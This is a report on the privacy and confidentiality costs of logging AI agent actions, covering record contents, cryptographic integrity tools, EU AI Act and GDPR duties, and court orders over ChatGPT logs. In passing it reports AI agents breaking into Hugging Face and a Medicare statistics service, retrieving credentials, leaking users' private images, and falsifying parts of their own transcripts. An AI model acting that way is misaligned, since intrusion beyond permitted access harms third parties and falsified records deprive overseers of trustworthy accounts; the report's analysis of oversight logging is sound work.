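# Privacy and Confidentiality Costs of Complete Records of AI Agent Actions

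## What an agent action record contains and whom it exposes

An AI agent is a computer system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out by itself, step by step. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses each step, such as searching a database, running code, sending an email or making a payment. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the model settles the order and number of steps only during the work, so the same agent may do the same task in different ways. They have seen some tasks take a handful of steps and others take thousands.

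Nobody can know in advance exactly what an agent will do, so the people responsible for it need to find out afterwards what it did. An agent action record is a stored entry of what an agent did, when, with which tool and inputs, and with what result. A log is an ordered collection of these records. With a log, a company can find the step at which a task went wrong, and a customer can contest a payment. The log also holds whatever the agent handled, which may include diagnoses, passwords and prices. Law and cryptography both bear on how much of the log people can hide or delete while the rest still serves as evidence.

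### What the record holds

A minimal record has three parts. Kaptein and colleagues describe each step by its type (a call to the language model, a call to a tool, or a handover to another agent), the data that went in and the data that came out. In practice, a full record also includes the prompt, which contains the user's request and any standing instructions from the deployer, the organisation or person that uses the agent in its own work. It often includes a plan, in which the model writes out its reasoning. It also includes the tool call, its arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool, such as an email address) and the result, along with the agent's identity and the time. Where software checks each action against the deployer's rules before it happens, the log also records the result of the check.

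An ordinary web server log contains much less, typically one short line per request with a network address, a time, the page requested and a code for success or failure, in a format a programmer fixed beforehand. That is usually enough, because a conventional application ties each permission to a logged-in user and a particular object or transaction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's action may be several steps removed from the original request, with retrieved documents, tool outputs and other agents in between.

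Explaining such an action requires the log to keep the intermediate text as well. Much of it is free text, so nobody can predict which field will hold a diagnosis. The output of an early step also becomes part of the input to later ones, so a log that keeps every input in full will store the same diagnosis many times.

### A clinic books an appointment

In an invented case, a receptionist at a small clinic asks the clinic's agent to arrange a patient's appointment with an oncologist. The agent emails the oncologist and pays a 180-euro deposit. The clinic lets the agent pay up to 250 euros without asking anyone. The booking tool sends the email and the money together, so one record covers both.

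| Field | Entry | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42 | When the clinic dealt with the case |
| Agent | The clinic's booking agent | Which organisation acted |
| Tool | Send request and pay deposit | What kind of action it was |
| Recipient | The oncologist's work email address | Who the specialist is, and what the illness may be |
| Subject | "Appointment for", then the patient's full name | Who the patient is |
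| Body | Symptoms, a test result, possible dates, a phone number | The patient's state of health and how to reach them |
| Amount | 180 euros | What the specialist charges as a deposit |
| Payment memo | The patient's name and file number | Which file at the clinic belongs to the payment |

The spending limit is not in the table because it is part of the clinic's rules. To check that the agent stayed within it, an inspector needs the amount spent and the limit, but no information about the patient.

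Real systems handle similar entries. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes software that checks and records the actions of companies' agents. One of its test cases is an email whose subject line gives a patient's number and mentions a discharge summary.

### Who is exposed

The patient has the most to lose, despite never having used the agent. In European data protection law, the patient is a data subject, the identifiable person whom personal data is about. Surapani and colleagues place users and data subjects together at the top of their hierarchy, as the people from whom an agent's authority comes. But in the clinic's case, the user and the data subject are different people. The receptionist gave the instruction, and the patient may not even know that there is an agent, let alone a log they could check for mistakes.

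The record shows what the receptionist, who is the user, asked for and when. A year of such records gives a fairly close account of how they do their job. The record also exposes the referral partners and internal rules of the clinic, which is the deployer. The specialist only received an email, but the log contains their address and deposit, and will contain their reply if the agent reads it.

The last party exposed is the provider, the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market. The log contains the provider's secrets because it records the model's reasoning and standing instructions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced this exposure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Three outside researchers examined the agents' transcripts and quoted over 100 passages of raw model reasoning in a private report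 to the company. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty such passages on intellectual property grounds, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### Content, metadata and patterns

An action record can help identify a patient even after its content is removed. Suppose the clinic blanks out the subject line with the patient's name, the body with the test result, and the payment memo. The time, agent, tool, recipient and amount remain. These are metadata, data about the action rather than its substance, and they still show that somebody at this clinic needed an oncologist on a Monday morning. A colleague who remembers who was in the waiting room could probably identify the patient.

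Oswal acknowledges this leak. If an agent contacts a specialist medical service, the service's name alone reveals the kind of problem a person has, even with every identifier removed. Oswal offers no remedy, because software cannot enforce a rule about which services an agent may contact without knowing which service it is contacting. An email domain reveals almost nothing if it belongs to a large public provider, but it comes close to identifying the practice if it belongs to one with two doctors.

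Some patterns appear only when someone reads many records together, so an editor who cleans records one at a time can easily miss them. A booking with the same oncologist every three weeks looks like a course of chemotherapy. A competitor who could count the deposits would learn how many patients the clinic refers and to whom. Oswal similarly observes that email domains reveal an organisation's correspondents over time.

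### The case for keeping everything

Minimal records can miss the violations that organisations care about, which Kaptein and colleagues argue often lie in a sequence of actions. Reading a database or emailing an outsider is harmless by itself. Reading confidential data and then emailing an outsider may be a leak, but someone who sees only one of the two steps cannot tell. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools among the things investigators need. It recommends that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

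For example, in June 2026 an unreleased model that OpenAI was training and testing gained access to a non-public part of the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The model was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI discovered the access only in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier activity because of the Hugging Face incident. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the review allowed the company to tell the Australians that the model had run commands, written files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but had not accessed individual patient records. The last point was the one that mattered to patients, and it is hard to see how anyone could have established it without a detailed trace of the session.

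The victim seems not to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency, according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The Hugging Face case developed similarly. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an internal alert followed on 19 July and that OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. Wijk and colleagues later reconstructed much of the incident from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages. Their data missed a small part of the activity, and agents had falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

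People without access to the provider's records have a harder time attributing agent activity. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that Transluce, a research group that looked for traces of agents on US government systems, could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI.

Keeping a log does not guarantee that anyone will read it in time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the Medicare access took place on 18 June and that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, by an email to a publicly available address. Reading is also expensive, and ACS puts the material under review at around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and the cost at more than 500,000 US dollars a day.

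### The log holds what it should protect

A full record of the Medicare session would include the result of each step, and therefore the credentials and internal files that the model retrieved. Anyone who opened the log to find out how bad the breach was would receive the same material as the intruder. Kaptein and colleagues describe this as a general problem, writing that the audit trail "contains the sensitive data it aims to protect".

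They suggest that organisations might split the log in two. The organisation would always keep the metadata and give auditors broad access to it. The content would be under stricter controls and available only during incident investigations. This would help the clinic's patient a good deal, since the name and the test result would move to the restricted part, but it would not hide the oncologist's address if the clinic classed that as metadata.

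Oswal notes that engineers build audit logs to be hard to change and that organisations keep them for years, so a patient's name recorded by accident stays in the log. Some laws require companies to keep such logs, and courts or police may demand them. The longer a log is kept, the greater the chance that its custodian, meaning whoever physically holds it and can grant or refuse access, will have to hand it over or will lose it to a thief.

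Removing identities from a record can harm the people it protects, because it can make it impossible to warn them when their information leaks. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that the company could not warn the owners because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to them. Those images came from data for training and testing models, not from an action log. But a clinic that had removed every name from its only record of an email would also be unable to warn the people affected if the email had gone to the wrong address.

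### Six cryptographic tools

Most technical proposals for easing the conflict combine a few standard tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any input, whether one word or a million records, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing the deposit from 180 to 181 euros produces a completely different fingerprint. No one has published a practical way to run the function backwards, but a hash does not hide data that someone can guess. There are only 25,001 possible amounts in whole cents between 0 and 250 euros, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second and look for the match.

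A commitment closes that gap by mixing in a secret random value before hashing. The commitment is c = H(r ‖ m), where m is the data, r is a long random number, H is the hash function and ‖ joins r and m end to end. The clinic can hand over c without revealing m, and cannot later claim that m was something else. To prove what m was, the clinic reveals m and r, together called the opening, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches c. Oswal's design stores a hash of the action's full details without a random value. An auditor can use that hash to check whether a candidate version of the details is exactly right, but an outsider who guesses every detail correctly can also use it to confirm the guess.

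A signer creates a digital signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. Changing a single character invalidates the signature, so a clinic can't black out a name in a signed record and still verify the record with the original signature. A valid signature shows who vouched for a record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

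Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. It hides the body of the email but not the existence of the record, and usually not its approximate size. Somebody also has to hold the key, and Oswal objects that with an audit log, the key holder is the party being audited.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it: hᵢ = H(recordᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁). If someone alters the clinic's September record, its hash changes and so does every later one. This makes the log append-only, meaning people can add entries but cannot change or remove them without detection. This works only if somebody outside has kept a copy of a recent hash, since otherwise the custodian can alter a record and recompute every hash from that point on. A chain also doesn't establish completeness (that the log contains every relevant event), because an action that nobody recorded leaves no gap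 in the chain.

A Merkle tree arranges hashes so that someone can check a single item without seeing the others. The custodian hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a record belongs under a given root, the custodian supplies the record and the neighbouring hashes on the way up, about 20 of them for a log of a million records. The same method works inside a single record. If the clinic's eight fields are at the bottom of a small tree, the clinic can show an inspector the amount and three hashes, and the inspector can check them against a signed root. One of those three hashes belongs to the payment memo, so each field needs a commitment instead of a plain hash. Otherwise the inspector could try names and file numbers until one matched.

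## Laws that require agent logs and laws that limit them

Two European Union laws have the most influence on what goes into an agent's log. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the providers and deployers of some systems to keep logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits the personal data that organisations may store, including in logs. The two laws conflict less than they seem to, largely because the AI Act requires less logging than people often assume.

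### What the AI Act requires

The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or safety components of those products. Annex I lists the relevant product laws. An agent that drafts emails or arranges meetings usually falls into neither group.

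artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires providers to design high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people notice when a system may be creating a risk or has changed substantially since its assessment. They must also support the provider's monitoring after the sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

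Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, but only for logs under their own control. The current wording of both articles appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The retention period must suit the system's intended purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article sets a maximum. The Act's ten-year retention period applies to technical documentation, which describes how the provider built and tested the system.

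### What the AI Act leaves open

For most systems, including hiring software and agents, the Act does not specify which fields a log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a database. Logs of these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

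Article 12 doesn't require full transcripts either. It refers to events, so a log could record that an agent called a payment tool at 10:42 and that the call succeeded, without including any of the prompt. Whether such a log is enough depends on the system. If an agent rejects job applicants and its log doesn't record the reasons, the log will hardly help anyone notice discrimination.

The text also does not require logs to be tamper-evident. An ordinary file that an administrator could edit appears to satisfy Article 12. The nearest rule, in Article 15, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It does not cover a custodian who edits its own log, so hash chains and outside copies of hashes remain voluntary.

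Such open wording encourages cautious companies to log more. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors does not satisfy Article 12 where people and high-risk AI work together. It says many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible, what a person had delegated, or whether anyone really exercised oversight. That seems right, but Article 12 mentions none of these matters, and its general wording could support a narrower reading. The broader reading would also reduce staff privacy. At the clinic, it could mean recording how the receptionist reviewed each draft and how often they overruled the agent.

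### When the duties begin

The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so as of December 2026 they do not yet oblige anyone to keep a log. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set these dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original start date of 2 August, which is often mistakenly given as the date the duties began.

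The confusion is understandable because 2 August 2026 is still the Act's general starting date. The transparency obligations generally apply from that day, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In the preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union says it delayed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready in time. Companies therefore lack documents that might have helped them determine what counts as a sufficient log.

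High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a new model counts as a significant change, an agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months may soon lose the exemption.

### What the GDPR limits

The GDPR already applies to every organisation in the EU whose agent logs contain personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Four of its provisions are most relevant to these logs.

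Article 6 requires a legal basis for storing the data. If the AI Act obliges a deployer to keep a log, that legal obligation can serve as the basis. A deployer that logs by choice will often have to rely on its legitimate interests. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, sets out the test for doing so. The deployer must name the interest clearly, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Health data, such as the test result in the clinic's email, also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, for example the one for providing medical care.

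The data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. People usually cite the rule against large logs, but the word "adequate" also counts against logs that record too little. For example, if a clinic keeps a log to settle disputes but omits the amounts, the log is inadequate for that purpose.

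The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) allows an organisation to keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The article doesn't specify a number of days, so each organisation has to set a period and be able to defend it.

Article 25 requires organisations to build these limits into a system from the start and make them the default. This matters for agents because developers find it convenient to log every prompt and tool result in full. A deployer that leaves full logging on has made a choice under Article 25, even if nobody at the company discussed it.

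### Whether the two laws contradict each other

Several clauses reduce conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the AI Act provides that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, and that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, with exceptions for correcting bias and for supervised testing. The six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Article 12 requires logging only of relevant events, which is close to what data minimisation would require anyway. The GDPR also accepts a legal obligation as a reason to process data. A deployer that keeps a modest log for the six months that Article 26(6) requires should therefore be able to comply with both laws.

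The practical effect of the clause about data protection law is less clear. The GDPR contains no retention period for logs that could replace the six months. Its storage limitation rule lets personal data be kept for as long as the purpose requires, and a legal duty to keep a log for six months is a fairly good reason to need it that long. The GDPR therefore probably limits mainly what the log contains during those six months and how much longer it may be kept. EU judges have struck down laws that made telecom companies store everybody's data, but nobody has yet had to comply with Article 26(6), and nobody has challenged it in court.

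The conflict begins when a deployer logs more than the AI Act requires, or keeps logs for longer. For example, the Act does not require a company to keep every prompt for three years in case somebody sues, so a company that does this must justify everything beyond the Act's requirements under the GDPR. It may be able to do so if customers do bring a particular kind of claim that the prompts would help settle, but not merely because the data might be useful.

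People often discover only later which records they needed. In the Medicare case, about two months passed before OpenAI looked, so a strict policy of deleting logs after 30 days would have destroyed evidence that a six-month policy would have preserved. This is a good reason to keep some record of an agent's actions for several months even where no law requires it, but a much weaker reason to keep all the content for years.

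The maximum fine is higher for logging too much than for logging too little, but fines don't clearly push companies towards either side. The maximum for breaching the GDPR's basic principles is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching the AI Act's logging duties, it is 15 million euros or 3%, and small companies face the lower of the two figures.

### What data protection authorities have said about agents

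The AEPD published its guide on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The guide treats activity logs as a kind of "shadow memory", separate from the memory an agent uses for its work. The AEPD regards these logs as a protection for data subjects when they let an organisation audit what happened and deter abuse, but warns that they can become "hyper-surveillance" of users when they record more than privacy and cybersecurity require. Employees with access may break confidentiality, outsiders may steal the data, and the organisation may be tempted to reuse the prompts to adjust its models.

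The guide also warns that when one language model serves several activities, its own log collects the prompts from all of them. If the clinic used the same model for bookings, unpaid bills and staff rotas, a single file could show that a patient has cancer, owes money and was treated by a nurse who is about to go on leave. If an outside company runs the model, that file is also held outside the clinic.

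The AEPD's remedy is a selective "no log" policy, under which the shared component records only the source and type of each request. The content goes into a separate log for each activity, under that activity's own rules. The guide also recommends setting strict deletion periods for each category of data and replacing users' identities with pseudonyms.

However, the same AEPD guide also recommends extensive logging. To make data traceable, the AEPD wants organisations to record the information that all reasoning processes handle, the sources the agent consults, and the inputs and outputs of the services it uses. It also recommends an "integrity-controlled record" of decisions and actions, which goes further than Article 12. Separate logs solve part of this problem by preventing the same content from accumulating in several places. The guide gives no general measure of how much content a single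 log should hold, and it probably couldn't, because the right amount depends on the activity.

An example in the AEPD's guide suggests that it is better to start by limiting the data an agent retrieves. To check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. The guide uses the example to explain data minimisation in general, but it also applies to logs. If a log stores tool results, downloading the list will leave every guest's name in it, which the agent can avoid by asking about one person.

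The UK has its own version of the GDPR but is outside the EU's AI Act, so British organisations face limits on logs without the Act's duty to keep them, unless they also operate in the EU or people there use their systems' output. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, tells organisations in *Data protection and privacy risks* not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". This advice concerns what an agent may read, but a rule at least as strict should probably apply to what the log keeps afterwards.

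The ICO is more concerned about whether anyone can use agent logs than about whether they are excessive. It expects that agents may have to document their decisions in a readable, verifiable and accurate form, and that organisations may need a separate system, or even another agent, to monitor the logs and intervene. It warns about surveillance by personal assistants that gather information from many services, but only the AEPD explicitly warns about excessive logs.

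The ICO is also concerned about false information in an agent's memory, which can distort many later decisions. If the clinic's agent wrongly stores that a patient has cancer, the clinic should correct the memory as soon as it notices. But the log should still show that the error was in the agent's memory when it sent the email, because otherwise nobody could explain why the email went to an oncologist. The clinic can keep the original log entry and attach a note correcting the error.

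### How financial law handles records

Under the AI Act, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep their AI logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires.

Some of these laws are far more specific than the AI Act. MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, requires investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages connected with client orders. They must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and must tell clients about the recording beforehand. A compliance officer can look up what to keep and for how long. But the firm stores the whole conversation, including anything private the client mentions. Article 12 of the AI Act allows a smaller record, but the organisation has to work out for itself how small it can be.

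### The clinic's eight fields

The clinic's booking agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers systems that decide, for a public authority, who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that triage emergency patients. The agent only arranges and pays for an appointment that the clinic has already decided on. The Act therefore requires none of the eight fields in the agent's record, now or after December 2027.

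This would change if a public health authority had the agent decide which patients qualify for specialist care at public expense. If the clinic gave a general-purpose agent that new task, Article 25 of the AI Act would make the clinic the provider, with the provider's duties. The table compares the two cases. Its entries interpret the general rules, because neither law mentions these fields.

| Field | Booking agent, not high-risk | Eligibility agent, high-risk |
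|---|---|---|
| Time | Permitted | Required in practice |
| Agent | Permitted | Required in practice |
| Tool | Permitted | Required in practice |
| Recipient | Permitted while the clinic may need to trace a misdirected email | Permitted on the same grounds |
| Subject, with the patient's name | Hard to justify if a file number would do | Hard to justify if a file number would do |
| Body, with symptoms and a test result | Hard to justify once the clinic has checked the email | Probably required where it influenced the decision |
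| Amount | Permitted while someone could dispute the deposit | Permitted on the same grounds |
| Payment memo, with name and file number | File number permitted, name hard to justify | File number or a similar link probably required |

The eligibility agent would also need a ninth field for its decision, and the required entries would have to be kept for at least six months. The law sets no retention period for the booking agent's log. The clinic might delete the body of the email soon after the appointment and keep the time, tool and amount until the patient and the specialist can no longer contest the deposit. National laws often require clinics to keep medical files and accounts for years, but they do not usually require a second copy of the test result in the agent's log.

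The GDPR makes it unlawful to keep a field once it is no longer needed for a legitimate purpose, rather than banning particular fields by name. The same entry can therefore be lawful in September and unlawful the following spring. The file number is a useful compromise because the clinic can use it to find and warn the patient if an email is misdirected, while someone who steals only the log can't look up the name. This is pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifiers so that the data can be linked to a person only by using separately kept information. The record is still personal data in the clinic's hands, so the clinic must delete it on time, or earlier if the patient successfully requests erasure.

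## Who holds agent logs and who can obtain them

The clinic's deletion schedule covers only the clinic's own copy of the log. If the booking agent runs on an outside company's model, that company may also have a copy of the prompt containing the test result. The booking service has a record of the request and the deposit. A receptionist who ran the agent on a personal laptop would hold the log themselves, and the clinic could pay an independent firm to store it. These parties see different parts of the log, and some have more reason than others to change or hide it.

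### Five possible custodians

| Custodian | What it can read | Whether it can alter or withhold the log | Who can compel it to hand the log over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Everything that passes through its model, if it stores it | Both, unless outsiders hold hashes or a court steps in | Courts, police and regulators, for many deployers at once |
| Deployer | The full log of its own agent | Both, often with a motive | Courts, police and regulators, and data subjects for their own data |
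| User | The full log, if the agent runs on the user's device | Both | Courts and police, one person at a time |
| Service the agent calls | The requests it received and its replies | Both, for its own side only | Courts, police and regulators, for its own side, and data subjects for their own data |
| Independent third party | Whatever the others deposit, which may be only hashes | Both, usually with less motive | Courts and police, for whatever it can read |

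The provider is the most attractive target for anyone who wants logs in bulk, because one successful demand can obtain records about the customers of thousands of deployers. How much the provider has available to hand over depends on the contract. OpenAI normally removes chats within 30 days after a user deletes them, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations.

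The deployer knows things that the provider may not, such as the clinic's 250-euro limit. It also has the clearest motive to tamper with the log, since a record showing that the agent overpaid is evidence against the clinic. The patient's one way to obtain log entries about them is a request under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The request goes to the clinic, even if another company runs the model, because the clinic decides why and how the data is used.

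The service that the agent calls keeps its own record, which is useful for checking the deployer's. If the clinic changes its log to show a deposit of 150 euros, the booking service's entry will still show 180. But the service usually doesn't know why the agent made the request and, like Australia's Medicare agency, may not notice that anything is wrong.

An independent third party has less reason to lie, but giving it a readable copy of the logs creates another copy that a thief could steal or a court could demand. If it holds only hashes, it can show that a record was altered and has almost nothing to leak. It could also store encrypted receipts that only the agent's owner can open.

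### The order to keep deleted chats

The best evidence of how courts treat a provider's logs comes from a copyright dispute about ChatGPT. The New York Times, other newspapers and a group of authors accuse OpenAI of using their work without permission. A federal court in New York is handling 16 such lawsuits together, according to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Most of the logs at issue are ordinary conversations. A provider's agent logs also contain prompts and outputs, along with tool calls and their results.

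The newspapers wanted to search the logs for answers that reproduced their articles, so in January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but she asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she had no clear answer, and the newspapers had told her that the volume of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

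The phrase "output log" is misleading. According to a later order on sampling in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, the preserved table contains users' prompts as well as the answers.

OpenAI (2025) wrote to Wang the next day that her order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it was keeping anyway. Wang's second *Order* (2025), of 16 May, rejected the request and repeated an example she had given in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If people who infringe copyright delete more often than others, a sample of the remaining chats will understate the infringement.

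The point about sampling is sound, but nobody had yet shown that the deleted chats were different. Wang encouraged the two sides to propose a way to find out. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports.

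The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover Enterprise customers or universities on the Edu plan. OpenAI stored the data separately and said only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. Wang told a hearing on 27 May that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

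OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue saving the logs of accounts linked to several dozen web domains that the newspapers had named, wherever the requests came from.

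*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a single region, product or group of users. A deployer with such a system could preserve the disputed bookings in an agent log and go on deleting the rest.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The preservation order is separate from a second dispute, which concerns 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. That set excludes deleted chats, temporary chats and chats from Enterprise accounts, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Some press accounts merge the order with the second dispute, which gives the impression that the newspapers received chats users had deleted.

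The two sides negotiated the size of the sample. According to OpenAI's memorandum to Judge Stein (OpenAI, 2025), the newspapers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the newspapers accepted. In October 2025 they disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI should hand over. The newspapers wanted all of it, while OpenAI wanted to search it and provide only the chats connected to the newspapers' articles.

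Wang's *Order* of 7 November required OpenAI to give the newspapers the whole sample, with identifying details removed. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why that removal and the existing protective order did not protect its users. A protective order restricts who may read evidence, such as business secrets or private data, and what they may do with it. She also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by music publishers, in which a California court had ordered Anthropic to produce its entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, and that the court had therefore never weighed the harm to privacy from forcing a company to produce one.

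On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider, and the next day she extended the order to the authors. Stein affirmed Wang's rulings on 5 January 2026, writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

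### OpenAI's privacy argument

OpenAI's main argument was that the chats belonged to people who were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object. A chat that describes someone's finances, immigration status or medical history can still be harmful after names, contact details and numbers are removed, and OpenAI's software was not designed to remove those descriptions. Removing identifiers also doesn't guarantee anonymity. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters worked out who one of them was.

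OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The Times had resisted producing logs of its staff's use of OpenAI's models, partly by invoking the protection of journalists' sources, and Wang had refused to order their production. OpenAI asked why the same kind of private content deserved less protection when it came from people outside the case.

It proposed instead to search the sample for agreed terms and for runs of words copied from the newspapers' articles. Automated classifiers would sort the rest by topic, so that both sides could study how people use ChatGPT without reading the chats. The newspapers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to their work, which is 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million.

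### The court's three safeguards

*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists the three safeguards Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. Wang also found that the unrelated chats mattered to the case. OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission, depends partly on how people generally use ChatGPT. Stein added that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

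The smaller sample reduces the number of people affected but doesn't protect those whose chats are in it. The protective order is more useful because recipients can be penalized for misusing the data, although they can still read it. OpenAI's objection to relying on the removal of identifiers seems right, and it would apply even more strongly to agent logs because an action often leaves a matching entry elsewhere. Anyone with access to the oncologist's bookings could match the time and the 180-euro deposit to a patient, even if the clinic's log contained no name.

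OpenAI's proposal also had a weakness, because the company would have controlled the searches of its own logs. As Data Privacy and Security Insider notes, the other side may then be unable to check that the results are complete. Even a company acting in good faith could miss evidence because its search terms were poor. Letting an independent expert run the searches might have met both concerns, though it would have taken time and money.

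Stein's treatment of *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010) matters most for agents. In that case, an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations because the judge had not limited it to the relevant ones. Stein distinguished the case because ChatGPT users, unlike people on a tapped phone, gave their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The clinic's patient told a doctor about their symptoms, and a receptionist's agent, not the patient, passed the information to the model provider. A future court could accept a stronger privacy claim from such a person, but it would first have to notice that the logs contain information about people other than the user.

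Judges may also distinguish between products. OpenAI reports that Judge Wang told the parties in May 2025 to study logs from its business interface using classifiers and other information about the chats, without reading their content. Companies often build agents on that interface, so this approach would suit agent logs better than the order for 20 million chats would.

### Conversations with an AI about a legal case

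US law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and separately protects material prepared for litigation, known as work product. In *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant claimed both protections for his written exchanges with the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against him on 10 February 2026 and published an opinion a week later. Rakoff held that the exchanges were not confidential and that Heppner had not written them at his lawyers' direction, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026).

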